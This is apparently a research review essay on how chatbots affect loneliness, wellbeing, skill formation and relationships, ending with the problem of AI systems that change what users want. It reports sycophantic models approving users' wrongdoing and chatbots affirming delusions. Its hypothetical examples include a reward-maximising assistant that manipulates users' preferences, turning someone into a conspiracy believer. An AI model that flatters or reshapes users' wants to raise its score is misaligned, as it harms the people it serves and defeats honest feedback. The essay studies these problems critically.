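Before and after the month, participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Warm and cold chatbots led to almost the same results. The difference was −0.02 standard deviations for emotional health (95 per cent interval −0.10 to 0.06) and 0.05 for social health (−0.04 to 0.13).

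These intervals rule out a large average effect, but not one as small as the 0.06 standard deviation improvement in people who left Facebook for six weeks. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so comparing warm and cold chatbots would not have shown whether a month with any chatbot made people lonelier.

The gap in emotional health between people who discussed their feelings and people who discussed politics is 0.06 standard deviations in one version of the paper and 0.09 in another. The researchers assigned the topics at random, so the topics probably caused the gap, though it is small enough that chance could account for it.

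The comparison with people who had only one conversation, which pointed to an opportunity cost, also differs between versions. The politics group's improvement is 0.09 in one and 0.16 in the other. In the version with the larger figure, the emotional group's difference is listed as −0.01, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.10. Its midpoint is above zero, so the minus sign may be a misprint, but the difference is negligible either way.

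The researchers didn't randomise that comparison, so the emotional conversations may have done harm after all. Suppose that taking part for a month, with a paid task every weekday, raised everyone's emotional health by 0.1. The politics conversations would then have had little effect, and the emotional ones would have lowered emotional health by 0.1, cancelling the gain. A missed benefit is a more natural reading than harm, but confirming it would take a trial with a randomly assigned group that used no chatbot.

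### Advice that people follow

Kirk and colleagues assigned participants a topic whether or not anything was troubling them. Luettgau and colleagues let people choose whether to answer questions about their health, career or relationships, then had most of them talk to a chatbot that gave advice on that subject. Eight groups got slightly different kinds of advice from GPT-4o, and a ninth talked to it about hobbies.

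Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of people in the advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5 per cent of the hobby group, whose advice was presumably about smaller things. Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62 per cent followed the advice.

People's wellbeing dipped after the advice conversations, perhaps because they had spent twenty minutes thinking about a problem, but by the follow-up it was about the same as the hobby group's. People reported higher wellbeing at follow-up if the chatbot had known personal details about them, so personalised advice may do some good.

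More worryingly, the trial suggests that most people would probably act on bad advice too. The researchers couldn't test this because they used a program that replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one such reply in a single short conversation.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which MIT and OpenAI researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who chose freely, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence at first compared with text, but this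 advantage shrank among heavy users.

The trial's best-known finding is that people who used ChatGPT most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk each day, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it. The randomised parts of the trial are better evidence of cause, and they found much smaller and more mixed effects.

### Relief from loneliness, and what else could have helped

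*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2026) has the most encouraging results about ordinary companionship. People felt less lonely after a short conversation with a companion chatbot, and in one experiment the benefit recurred over a week of daily use. A review on an app company's website, *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), reports that short sessions reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person.

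A longer trial with a different comparison was less encouraging. According to the SmarterArticles blog post *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026), researchers led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia divided nearly 300 first-term university students into three groups for two weeks. One group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, one chatted daily with an AI companion designed to be as supportive as possible, and one wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another person became measurably less lonely.

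The two sets of results are compatible. De Freitas and colleagues mostly asked people how lonely they felt right after a conversation, while Li's team compared scores on a standard loneliness questionnaire from the start and end of the two weeks. A chatbot could make people feel less lonely after each conversation without reducing their loneliness over the two weeks.

This is also one of the clearest examples of chatbot users missing out on something better. They did about as well as the journal writers, so there is no sign that the chatbot harmed them, but texting a stranger would have done them more good. With only about a hundred students in each group, though, the trial could easily have missed a benefit of 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations from the chatbot. Outside a trial, few lonely people have someone to find them a willing stranger to text, so the journal is the more realistic comparison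 for someone who would otherwise have spent the evening alone.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Those who stopped for fourteen days became less lonely than those who stopped for one day, with an estimated effect of −0.10. Two weeks after they went back to using AI, the estimate was −0.16. They also met more people face to face and spent more time socialising during the experiment.

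About 84 per cent of these people said they used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and some described asking other people for help with things they would normally have given to the AI. So a chatbot could make its users lonelier just by being easier to ask than a colleague, even if it isn't warm or flattering.

The trial comes closer than the others to comparing life with AI and life without it. It still doesn't strictly prove harm, because participants replaced AI with human contact, which was probably what helped. But this may not matter much to a user deciding whether to cut back, since she would likely have more contact with people too.

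It is harder to explain why the effect lasted. If AI only took up time that people would otherwise spend together, loneliness should have started to return once they resumed using it. Perhaps they kept asking colleagues for help, or used AI less. Participants also knew they had given up AI, and some may have expected to feel better. The evidence also isn't overwhelming. If abstaining made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the first about 3 times in 100, and one at least as large as the second about 2 times in 100.

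### Surveys of people who use AI companions

Trials rarely last more than a month, so most evidence about longer use comes from surveys. The most widely reported is *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. It surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and 237 of them also shared their conversations.

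People who used the chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 lower than other users on the researchers' standardised wellbeing scale. The gap was wider for those who used them intensively or confided in them a lot. In general, though, people who used the chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing.

The researchers surveyed everyone once, so they can't tell whether using a chatbot for companionship lowered anyone's wellbeing. They found that people with fewer friends were more likely to use one this way, which could produce a gap in wellbeing between these users and others even if the chatbot had no effect. Suppose that half of 1,000 users have few friends and rate their lives at 5, and the other half have many friends and rate theirs at 7. If 20 per cent of the first half and 5 per cent of the second use a chatbot for companionship, those 125 people will have an average rating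 of 5.4, against about 6.1 for everyone else. Researchers can adjust for the number of friends, but not for things the survey didn't ask about, such as a divorce or a bereavement.

Public accounts of the study often dropped this caution, and two made claims that its survey does not support. Stanford University (2026) quoted Diyi Yang, who led the study, as saying that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The OECD's *AI Companions Linked to Increased Loneliness and Poorer Well-Being* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, classed the study as a case in which chatbots had "directly led to psychological harm".

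Following people over time gives useful but limited evidence. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Most of those who had used the chatbots intensively at the start still did. Among the 331 who kept using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

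People's initial chatbot use didn't directly predict their wellbeing a year later, after accounting for their earlier wellbeing and current use. The researchers did find an indirect link. Users whose current use was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people, and each additional standard deviation of time with other people went with about 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives a wellbeing loss of about 0.02 standard deviations, roughly a third of the benefit of leaving Facebook.

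Even that small figure may not be an effect of the chatbot. The researchers measured current use, time with other people and final wellbeing in the same survey, so the same pattern would appear if people became depressed during the year, stopped seeing friends and turned to a chatbot. Nearly two thirds of the original users didn't return, and they may have fared differently from those who did.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) reports a larger study that followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for twelve months. According to Moen, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and more loneliness predicted more use. If both effects are real, a lonely person could turn to chatbots more and become lonelier as a result. A one-time survey would also overstate the chatbot's effect, because part of the difference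 in loneliness between heavier and lighter users would have existed beforehand.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared Reddit posts that people wrote in the year before and the year after they started using Replika, a companion chatbot, with posts by people who hadn't used it. After starting, the nearly 2,000 Replika users showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than the comparison groups. But in interviews with 18 users, the researchers heard that people had turned to AI during periods of loneliness, grief or separation. People going through a separation may well get worse for a while with or without a chatbot, and a comparison based on earlier posts can't fully correct for that.

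Together, the surveys give reason to suspect that heavy use of chatbots for companionship makes some people lonelier, mostly by replacing time spent with other people. Zhao and colleagues' findings fit this suspicion, and they are better evidence because people were chosen at random to stop using AI.

### A chatbot built to treat symptoms

Some chatbots produce gains that last at least a couple of months. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. The researchers randomly assigned 210 adults who had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, to use Therabot for four weeks or join a waiting list.

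After four weeks, average depression scores (out of 27) had fallen by 6.1 points among people using Therabot and 2.6 points among people on the waiting list. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points, so the gap had grown slightly, from 3.5 points to 3.7. Participants could keep using Therabot in the second month, so the trial doesn't show how long the benefit lasts once people stop.

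A waiting list is a weak comparison because people on it know they are missing out on treatment, and some may put off other attempts to get better. A trial against a human therapist, or even a good self-help book, would probably find a smaller advantage or none. The participants also had symptoms to treat, which gave them more room to improve than the participants in most of the other trials.

Therabot is still a useful counterexample to the idea that comfort from a machine must wear off. Its developers trained it on expert-written conversations based on established therapies, and staff monitored its messages during the trial. The developers judged it by people's symptoms weeks later, not by whether people liked each reply. The trial is therefore evidence of what a chatbot can do when its developers aim at later welfare, but it provides little evidence about chatbots trained for approval.

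### Psychological crises

Averages can hide severe harm to a few people. Families in the United States have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, alleging that chatbots contributed to the suicides of relatives, some of them teenagers. Journalists and psychiatrists have described chatbots encouraging people who became convinced, during long conversations, that they had made a historic discovery or were the target of a conspiracy.

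Transcripts show that chatbots have sometimes affirmed delusions and responded badly to people in danger. Sharma and colleagues analysed Claude conversations and found users who acted on false beliefs that the chatbot had confirmed, so such behaviour isn't confined to the cases in the news. But transcripts can't show how a person would have fared without the chatbot. It may have caused a crisis, worsened one that had already begun, or just been in use when the crisis happened. OpenAI has denied in court that ChatGPT caused a user's death.

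Nobody knows how common such harm is. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 per cent had conversations that explicitly indicated possible suicidal plans or intentions. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. But these figures include users in distress whatever the cause, and many would have been in distress without ChatGPT. Some may have been helped by talking to it.

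The trials are far too small to settle the matter. If a month of use caused a crisis in one person in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 users would have about an 82 per cent chance of including no crises. Even if a trial of that size included none, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 670, or about 150,000 crises among 100 million users. For ethical reasons, researchers also avoid the kind of use that causes most concern. Luettgau and colleagues deliberately studied a single structured conversation in the general population and filtered out the replies most likely to do damage.

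Only the companies have enough users to measure rare harm. Suppose a developer randomly gave two versions of a chatbot to 10 million people each for a month, and one in 10,000, or 1,000 people, had a crisis with the first version. If the second version reduced the risk by a tenth, 900 people would have a crisis, and the difference of 100 would be more than twice what chance typically produces. The developer would still have to detect crises among people who stop using the chatbot or never mention a crisis to it, which would probably mean linking its records to health data with users' consent.

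## What agreeable, effortless help does to skills and relationships

The month-long chatbot trials mostly measured how people said they felt. Someone could finish the month in the same mood but worse at writing a difficult letter or making up after a quarrel, and a mood questionnaire wouldn't detect the decline.

Learning a skill and maintaining a relationship both depend on doing things that feel bad at the time. A pupil who is stuck on an equation would rather be given the answer, but she learns algebra by working it out. A man who has snapped at his sister would rather hear that she provoked him, but he keeps her trust by apologising. If a chatbot spares them that effort, an approval signal records their immediate relief but not the learning or trust they lose later.

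Effort isn't always useful. Working with a blunt pencil doesn't help a student learn algebra, and a student who has an AI format her footnotes probably loses nothing she will miss.

### A model of skill

Suppose an analyst writes reports without AI, and her output equals her skill, which starts at 100. In each period she loses 5 per cent of her skill through forgetting and gains 5 points from practice, so she stays at 100. Then she starts using an AI that adds 20 to her output but does much of the work, so that she gains only 3 points from practice:

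$$S_{t+1}=0.95\,S_t+3, \qquad \text{output}_t=S_t+20.$$

Her skill after $t$ periods is $60+40\times0.95^t$.

| Period | Skill | Output with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 120 |
| 5 | 91.0 | 111.0 |
| 10 | 83.9 | 103.9 |
| 13 | 80.5 | 100.5 |
| 14 | 79.5 | 99.5 |
| 30 | 68.6 | 88.6 |
| Eventually | 60 | 80 |

Her output jumps to 120, drops below 100 in period 14 and settles at 80. By period 32, she has produced less in total than she would have without the AI.

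If she stops using the AI in period 14, her output drops from 99.5 to 79.5, and she needs another 14 periods to overtake what she would have produced with it. The delay is the same whenever she quits. A company that randomly took the AI away from half its users for fewer than 14 periods would therefore always find that the AI raised output, even among users the AI had already left worse off.

The result depends on the size of the boost and how much she still gains from practice. Her output eventually settles at 60 plus whatever the AI adds, so a boost of 40 or more would never leave her worse off while the tool is available. With a boost of exactly 40, her output would jump to 140 and then slide back to 100. With a boost of 50, she would keep a gain of 10. If the AI cut her gain from practice to 4 instead of 3, her skill would settle at 80, and a boost of 20 would be enough to break even.

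Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, analyse a similar model in which someone chooses how much a worker uses AI. A worker who uses it half the time ends up with half her potential skill. They prove that even someone who foresees this loss may sensibly choose the AI, because the gains come first and people value early gains more. In one example, AI is equally useful to novices and experts, and a fully skilled worker produces 1 unit without it. If the AI's own contribution is between 0.75 and 1.25, it is worth adopting but lowers long-run output. Above 1.25, it also raises long-run output.

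Caosun and Aral call it a "trap" when the worker would have been better off if nobody had adopted the AI. This can happen when the manager who makes the choice thinks only about the next few quarters or ignores what the skill is worth to the worker elsewhere. The manager may get no warning, because output rises in the short run whether or not skill is eroding, as *The Capability Transfer* (2026) points out.

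### Learning something new with AI

These models assume that people who lean on AI get less out of practice. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on pupils learning maths. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, their randomised trial ran for four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school. Pupils practised without AI, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a tutor version that gave hints but not answers, and then all took a test without AI.

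KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results relative to pupils who practised without AI:

| Help during practice | Practice problems solved | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% more | About the same |

A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots were a great success. But the ordinary chatbot harmed the pupils' maths, because they would have practised in class anyway and learned more without it. A pupil at home who would otherwise have skipped the problems might still learn something from doing them with a chatbot.

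*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, attributes the result to pupils trying to use the chatbot as a "crutch". Four sessions are too few to show what would happen over a school year. Pupils might fall further behind, or a bad test result might lead them to stop copying.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) similarly found that programmers who had access to AI help did worse on a later quiz. The 52 participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using a code library that was new to them. A random half could consult a GPT-4o-based assistant that could write the whole solution. On the quiz, taken without AI, this half averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic's summary. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 marks out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points.) The gap was largest on questions about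 finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves.

The assistant didn't make people significantly faster on average, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
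|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| They asked questions at first, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| It repeatedly checked or fixed their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| They asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| They asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| It wrote the code, then they asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked only about concepts scored about as well as people who had no AI. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked only about concepts may already have been keener to learn. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with tools that write code without needing a carefully worded question, as many coding tools now do.

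Both groups said they enjoyed the tasks a good deal. So effort doesn't always feel bad, and an AI that removes it may not even make people happier.

### Losing a skill one already has

Experienced doctors in Poland seem to have become worse at finding adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, after routinely using AI during colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four centres, according to The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies*. They compared 795 colonoscopies from before the centres introduced AI with 648 from afterwards, all carried out without AI.

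Before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without it. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* gives a 95 per cent interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If a loss of skill explains the whole drop, the doctors missed adenomas in about six more patients per hundred examined without AI.

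However, the researchers did not assign patients at random, so the patients whom doctors examined without AI once it was available may have differed from earlier patients. The drop remained after they adjusted for age and sex, but other differences could explain some of it.

Patients may still be better off overall. Scimex, which published a media release about the study, notes that many trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas while using AI. The doctors could be like the analyst with a boost of more than 40, who does better than before as long as she has the tool. To find out, researchers would have to compare detection rates before AI arrived with the rates of doctors who have used AI for months and are still using it.

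In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that developers train AI for immediate satisfaction at the expense of later welfare. Their evidence that expertise erodes includes *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026), a study of 42 doctors, physicists, treatment planners and administrators in a North American hospital system during their first year with an AI program that drafts radiation treatment plans for cancer patients.

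Planning became 15 per cent faster and the plans got slightly better. But a planner who used to draft three or four plans by hand now often stopped at one or two. A senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three planners said they had become slower at planning by hand. In one discussion, staff recalled near misses they hadn't previously connected with a loss of skill.

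The study by Ehsan and colleagues cannot establish that expertise gradually eroded, although Denton and colleagues say it found this. It relied mostly on interviews and observation and had no comparison group. The researchers checked unaided skill only informally, by asking a couple of planners to make a plan without the AI. The planners took longer than they used to, but nobody had timed them under the same conditions a year earlier. The study is better evidence that a hospital could miss such a loss, since one administrator asked what the problem was if everything looked good.

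### Whether people notice

People may misjudge what AI does for them, and an analyst who doesn't know that her skill is fading can't decide whether the extra output is worth it. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports a large experiment in which AI could make tasks feel quicker than they were, because they took less effort. In the Turkish trial, pupils who used AI overestimated how well they were learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

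The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study judged their own learning more accurately. Those who worked without AI said they had learned more, and they were right. So people can sometimes tell how much they have learned, at least when they have just struggled with a task. It is probably harder to notice a skill fading over a year when they rarely have to use it unaided.

### Skills that are worth losing

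Few drivers today could start a car with a crank handle, and they are no worse off. People have also worried about useful tools before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that Plato condemned writing for much the same reason that people now criticise AI, yet few people think literacy has made anyone stupider. The paper also cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' skills in arithmetic and problem-solving. It leaves open whether generative AI will break this pattern.

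A calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the pupil to decide what to calculate. A chatbot can do both, which may be why the ordinary chatbot harmed the Turkish pupils. This doesn't mean people should keep every skill that AI can replace. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because remembering the exact wording of commands will matter less as AI tools spread. They tested whether people could read code and find errors in it, because programmers need those skills to check the AI's code.

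A lost skill also matters if the tool may fail. With a boost of 50, the analyst eventually produces 110 with the AI and 60 without it. She comes out ahead on average unless the AI is unavailable more than a fifth of the time. But for a surgeon or a pilot, performance when the tool fails may matter more than the average.

Making the tool more reliable has an awkward side effect, which *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) sets out in a model. A worker who leaves a task to a working AI loses skill, and one who stays involved learns partly from the cases in which the AI fails. If $\pi$ is the chance of failure, $\gamma$ the speed of forgetting and $\phi$ the speed of learning, the worker keeps her skill when her level of involvement is

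$$h=\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+\phi\pi}.$$

Suppose learning is ten times as fast as forgetting. Then $h$ is 33 per cent if the AI fails one time in five, and 83 per cent if it fails one time in fifty. As failures become rarer, workers need more deliberate practice to stay ready for them, but their employer has less reason to pay for it.

Beginners may have the most to lose. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's gains from AI come mainly from experts who built their judgement before it existed, while firms hire fewer of the junior workers who would have become the next experts. If so, a firm could benefit from AI for years before it ran short of people who can tell when the AI is wrong.

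On an objective list theory, losing a skill can also be bad in itself, whether or not anyone still needs it.

### Help that teaches

AI can also be designed to build skills. Denton and colleagues cite evidence that tutoring programs from before generative AI improved learning, and early signs that carefully designed generative AI can too. In the analyst's case, a tool that added 20 to her output and left her practice unchanged would be a pure benefit. A tool that raised the skill she gains from practice from 5 to 6 would eventually lift her skill to 120, though her skill would drift back towards 100 if she stopped using it.

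The tutor in the Turkish trial avoided the harm that the ordinary chatbot did by giving hints instead of answers. Its users solved more than twice as many practice problems as pupils without AI, but did no better on the test. This is good evidence that design can prevent a loss, but not that this tutor taught anyone more maths.

Other designs put some effort back at a particular point. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) focuses on the start of a task, when people set goals and divide up the work before handing parts of it to an AI. Some of the cancer specialists invented their own methods. One made at least one plan a week without the AI. Another ran a weekly bet in which colleagues guessed the AI's plan before seeing it, with a coffee for the closest guess.

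These methods work only if people stick with them. A pupil with homework due in ten minutes can close the tutor and open a chatbot that gives answers.

### Making amends after a quarrel

Friends also say when they think someone has behaved badly. Chatbots do this less, partly because training on approval favours agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 AI models with people who had answered similar requests for advice. In the version that *Science* published in March 2026, the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did.

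The people in this comparison were popular Reddit commenters and professional advice columnists, who may be blunter than a friend would be. But the models also approved of some plainly bad behaviour. The researchers took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong, all cases where readers had voted that they were. On average, the models said the writer wasn't at fault in 51 per cent of these cases.

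Experiments published in *Science* had more than 2,400 participants. In one, which also appears in the 2025 draft, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. People with a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a 7-point scale than people with a non-sycophantic one. They were half a point less willing to make amends, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers 9 per cent higher and were more willing to use it again.

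People reported these intentions straight after the conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. Someone who is still angry that evening may apologise the next morning. Apologising less isn't always a loss, since some people apologise too readily to partners who treat them badly.

Even if the intentions carried over into behaviour, the effect on any one friendship might be modest. Suppose a friendship has a 10 per cent chance of ending after a quarrel if a woman makes no amends, and a 1 per cent chance if she does. If she makes amends after half her quarrels, the friendship has a 57 per cent chance of surviving ten of them. If a chatbot lowers that share to 45 per cent, the friendship's chance of surviving falls to 54 per cent. She would probably never trace a lost friendship to the chatbot, but across a million such friendships, about 26,000 more would end.

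It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from agreement and how much from the lack of criticism. In another of the experiments, people read about an invented quarrel and then saw a reply that either took the user's side or agreed with the readers who thought the user was wrong. Criticism may have caused some of the gap by making people humbler. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. After one conversation, users of the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did, and were no less able to see that person's side. The outcomes in the two studies aren't identical, but together they suggest that a sycophantic chatbot may do little harm compared with a neutral one, while depriving the user of a challenge that a frank friend would have given.

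A chatbot's agreement may also affect whether people turn to a friend at all. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot and then imagined discussing it with someone close to them. Those who had used a sycophantic chatbot expected that making that person understand would take slightly more effort, and were slightly more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough.

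In the three-week trial, people with the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with others as people with the neutral one did, but were less satisfied with that time. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, whom they rated only 0.13 points higher on average, compared with 0.56 points higher in the neutral group. Statistically, the smaller gap accounted for about 41 per cent of the difference in satisfaction. One explanation is that the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends.

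Denton and colleagues suggest that constant affirmation could also weaken social skills, because people get less practice at disagreeing and compromising. The user would then be like the analyst whose AI writes her reports, losing a skill through lack of practice. This is plausible, but neither Cheng's team nor Ibrahim's tested whether people had become worse at handling quarrels.

Letting users choose a franker chatbot may not help much. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and asked which they would most like to keep talking to. People chose the sycophantic one 54.6 per cent of the time. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

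## Whose judgement counts when the system changes what people want

Someone who picks a sycophantic chatbot over a franker one may regret it a year later. Or she may by then want only agreement from her friends, in which case she will say she chose well. If the chatbot has changed the standard she uses to judge her choice, her answer doesn't show whether she is worse off.

Chatbots can change what people want. In the month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots, people who used a warm one ended up with a stronger desire for companionship from AI. To judge whether such a change is good or bad, someone has to decide whether to go by what the person wanted before she used the system, what she wants at each moment, what she wants afterwards, or what she would want if she were fully informed.

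### Learning to play or learning to love listening

In an invented example, a woman listens to piano music in the evenings and would like to play. She values listening at 4 and playing at 10. Lessons succeed half the time, and failing is worth 0 to her, so lessons are worth 5 on average. An assistant that served these wants would suggest lessons.

Suppose the assistant instead sends her recordings, with enthusiastic notes, until she values listening at 9. Listening then beats lessons by 9 to 5 judged by her later wants, but loses by 4 to 5 judged by her earlier ones. By those earlier wants, she has missed a better option but is no worse off than when she started, because she was already listening in the evenings. Even after the change, she values being able to play at 10, above listening, and turns lessons down only because they might fail.

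One could try averaging the two sets of wants. If her earlier wants get a weight of $w$, listening scores $4w+9(1-w)$. This is more than 5 whenever $w$ is below 0.8, so the assistant's campaign comes out ahead in all those cases. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that any such average needs weights for past, present and future selves, and that it is hard to say what those weights should be.

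### How each judge can fail

Judging by people's earlier wants can trap them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts a case from Parfit about a man called Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it won't make him happy. An assistant encourages him until he becomes one, and he finds that he hates it. If the assistant goes by his original wants, it should keep him writing poetry for life.

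A system scored at each moment by what a person wants at that moment can raise its score by changing what they want. In another of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him the first one scores −100, but it turns him into a believer, and each one after that scores +100. If showing him nothing scores 0, showing him three or more scores higher. A system that maximises the total will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he never wanted to be one.

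A person has the most experience to judge by after the system has changed what she wants, but she may approve only because of that change. For example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does. She ends up eating badly and is quite happy about it. She would approve just as much after any manipulation that worked, so her approval can't be used to distinguish manipulation from help.

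Full information would settle some cases. The woman who resigned after talking to a chatbot would probably have stayed if she had known that her manager was about to retire. It wouldn't settle the piano case, because that woman could know everything about both lives and still prefer lessons before the campaign and listening after it. Tan and colleagues argue more generally that when wants change through drift or adaptation rather than learning or reasoning, the new wants are no better informed than the old. In practice, nobody can interview the fully informed person, so somebody else has to say what she would want, and a company may be tempted to conclude that she would want more of its product.

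Hedonists can avoid part of this problem by asking which life contains more pleasure, regardless of what anyone wants. The problem is most serious for desire theorists, who have to say which desires count.

### Rewards that change and can be influenced

Carroll and colleagues state the problem mathematically. In the standard model of a system that learns from rewards, a fixed function $R(s,a,s')$ scores each action $a$ by the situation $s$ in which the system takes it and the situation $s'$ that follows. The system looks for behaviour that maximises the expected total score over a horizon of $H$ steps.

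They add a variable $\theta$, which stands for everything about a person that affects how she scores things, including her wants, beliefs and moods. The system's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the outside world. The total becomes

$$U=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

and the designer has to specify which $\theta$ to use. The person before is $\theta_0$, the person at each moment is $\theta_t$, and the person afterwards is $\theta_H$. A designer can also pick one version of the person as the correct one, such as her fully informed self, written $\theta^*$.

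Suppose the piano scores are monthly, lessons are worth 5 a month on average from the start, and the campaign for listening takes three months to work. Over a year, the totals are:

| Whose wants | Lessons | Campaign for listening |
|---|---|---|
| Before ($\theta_0$) | 60 | 48 |
| At each moment ($\theta_t$) | 60 | 93 |
| Afterwards ($\theta_H$) | 60 | 108 |
| Fully informed ($\theta^*$) | Depends on what the designer thinks she would want | Depends on what the designer thinks she would want |

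If the system scores each month by her wants at the time, its choice depends on how many months it counts. Over three months, the campaign scores 12 and lessons score 15, so the system would suggest lessons. Over four months, the campaign scores 21 and lessons score 20, and after that the campaign's lead grows by 4 a month. Like an investment, changing her wants lowers the score at first and then raises it for as long as the change lasts.

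Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person who can have one of two sets of wants and can't go back after switching. If the long-run average score after the switch is higher than the best available without it, a system that looks far enough ahead will always cause the switch. A longer horizon also gives a system time for slower kinds of influence that take more than a few steps.

But looking further ahead can also weaken the incentive. Suppose the woman's enthusiasm for listening lasts three months, after which listening is worth only 1 a month. The campaign still yields more in total over any horizon from four to eight months, but lessons yield more from nine months onwards. Clickbait works like this, because people click now but trust the site less later. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

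Longer horizons therefore help when gains fade or turn into harms that people feel, but they can make the problem worse if the change in wants lasts. Training on ratings that users give months later, an obvious remedy for flattery, would penalise advice that people come to regret, but it would also reward any influence that leaves them permanently easier to please.

Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF comes close to judging answers by what people want after the system has influenced them, because raters compare answers after reading them. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come closer to judging each moment by what people want at that moment.

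They also tried a more cautious rule, under which a system may act only if every version of the person it could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as having no system. If the woman would otherwise carry on listening, this rule forbids lessons. Her present self prefers them, but the self who values listening at 9 does not, and that self's objection is enough to block them even if the assistant never creates her. The rule permits the campaign, since both versions of her rate it the same as the listening she would have done anyway.

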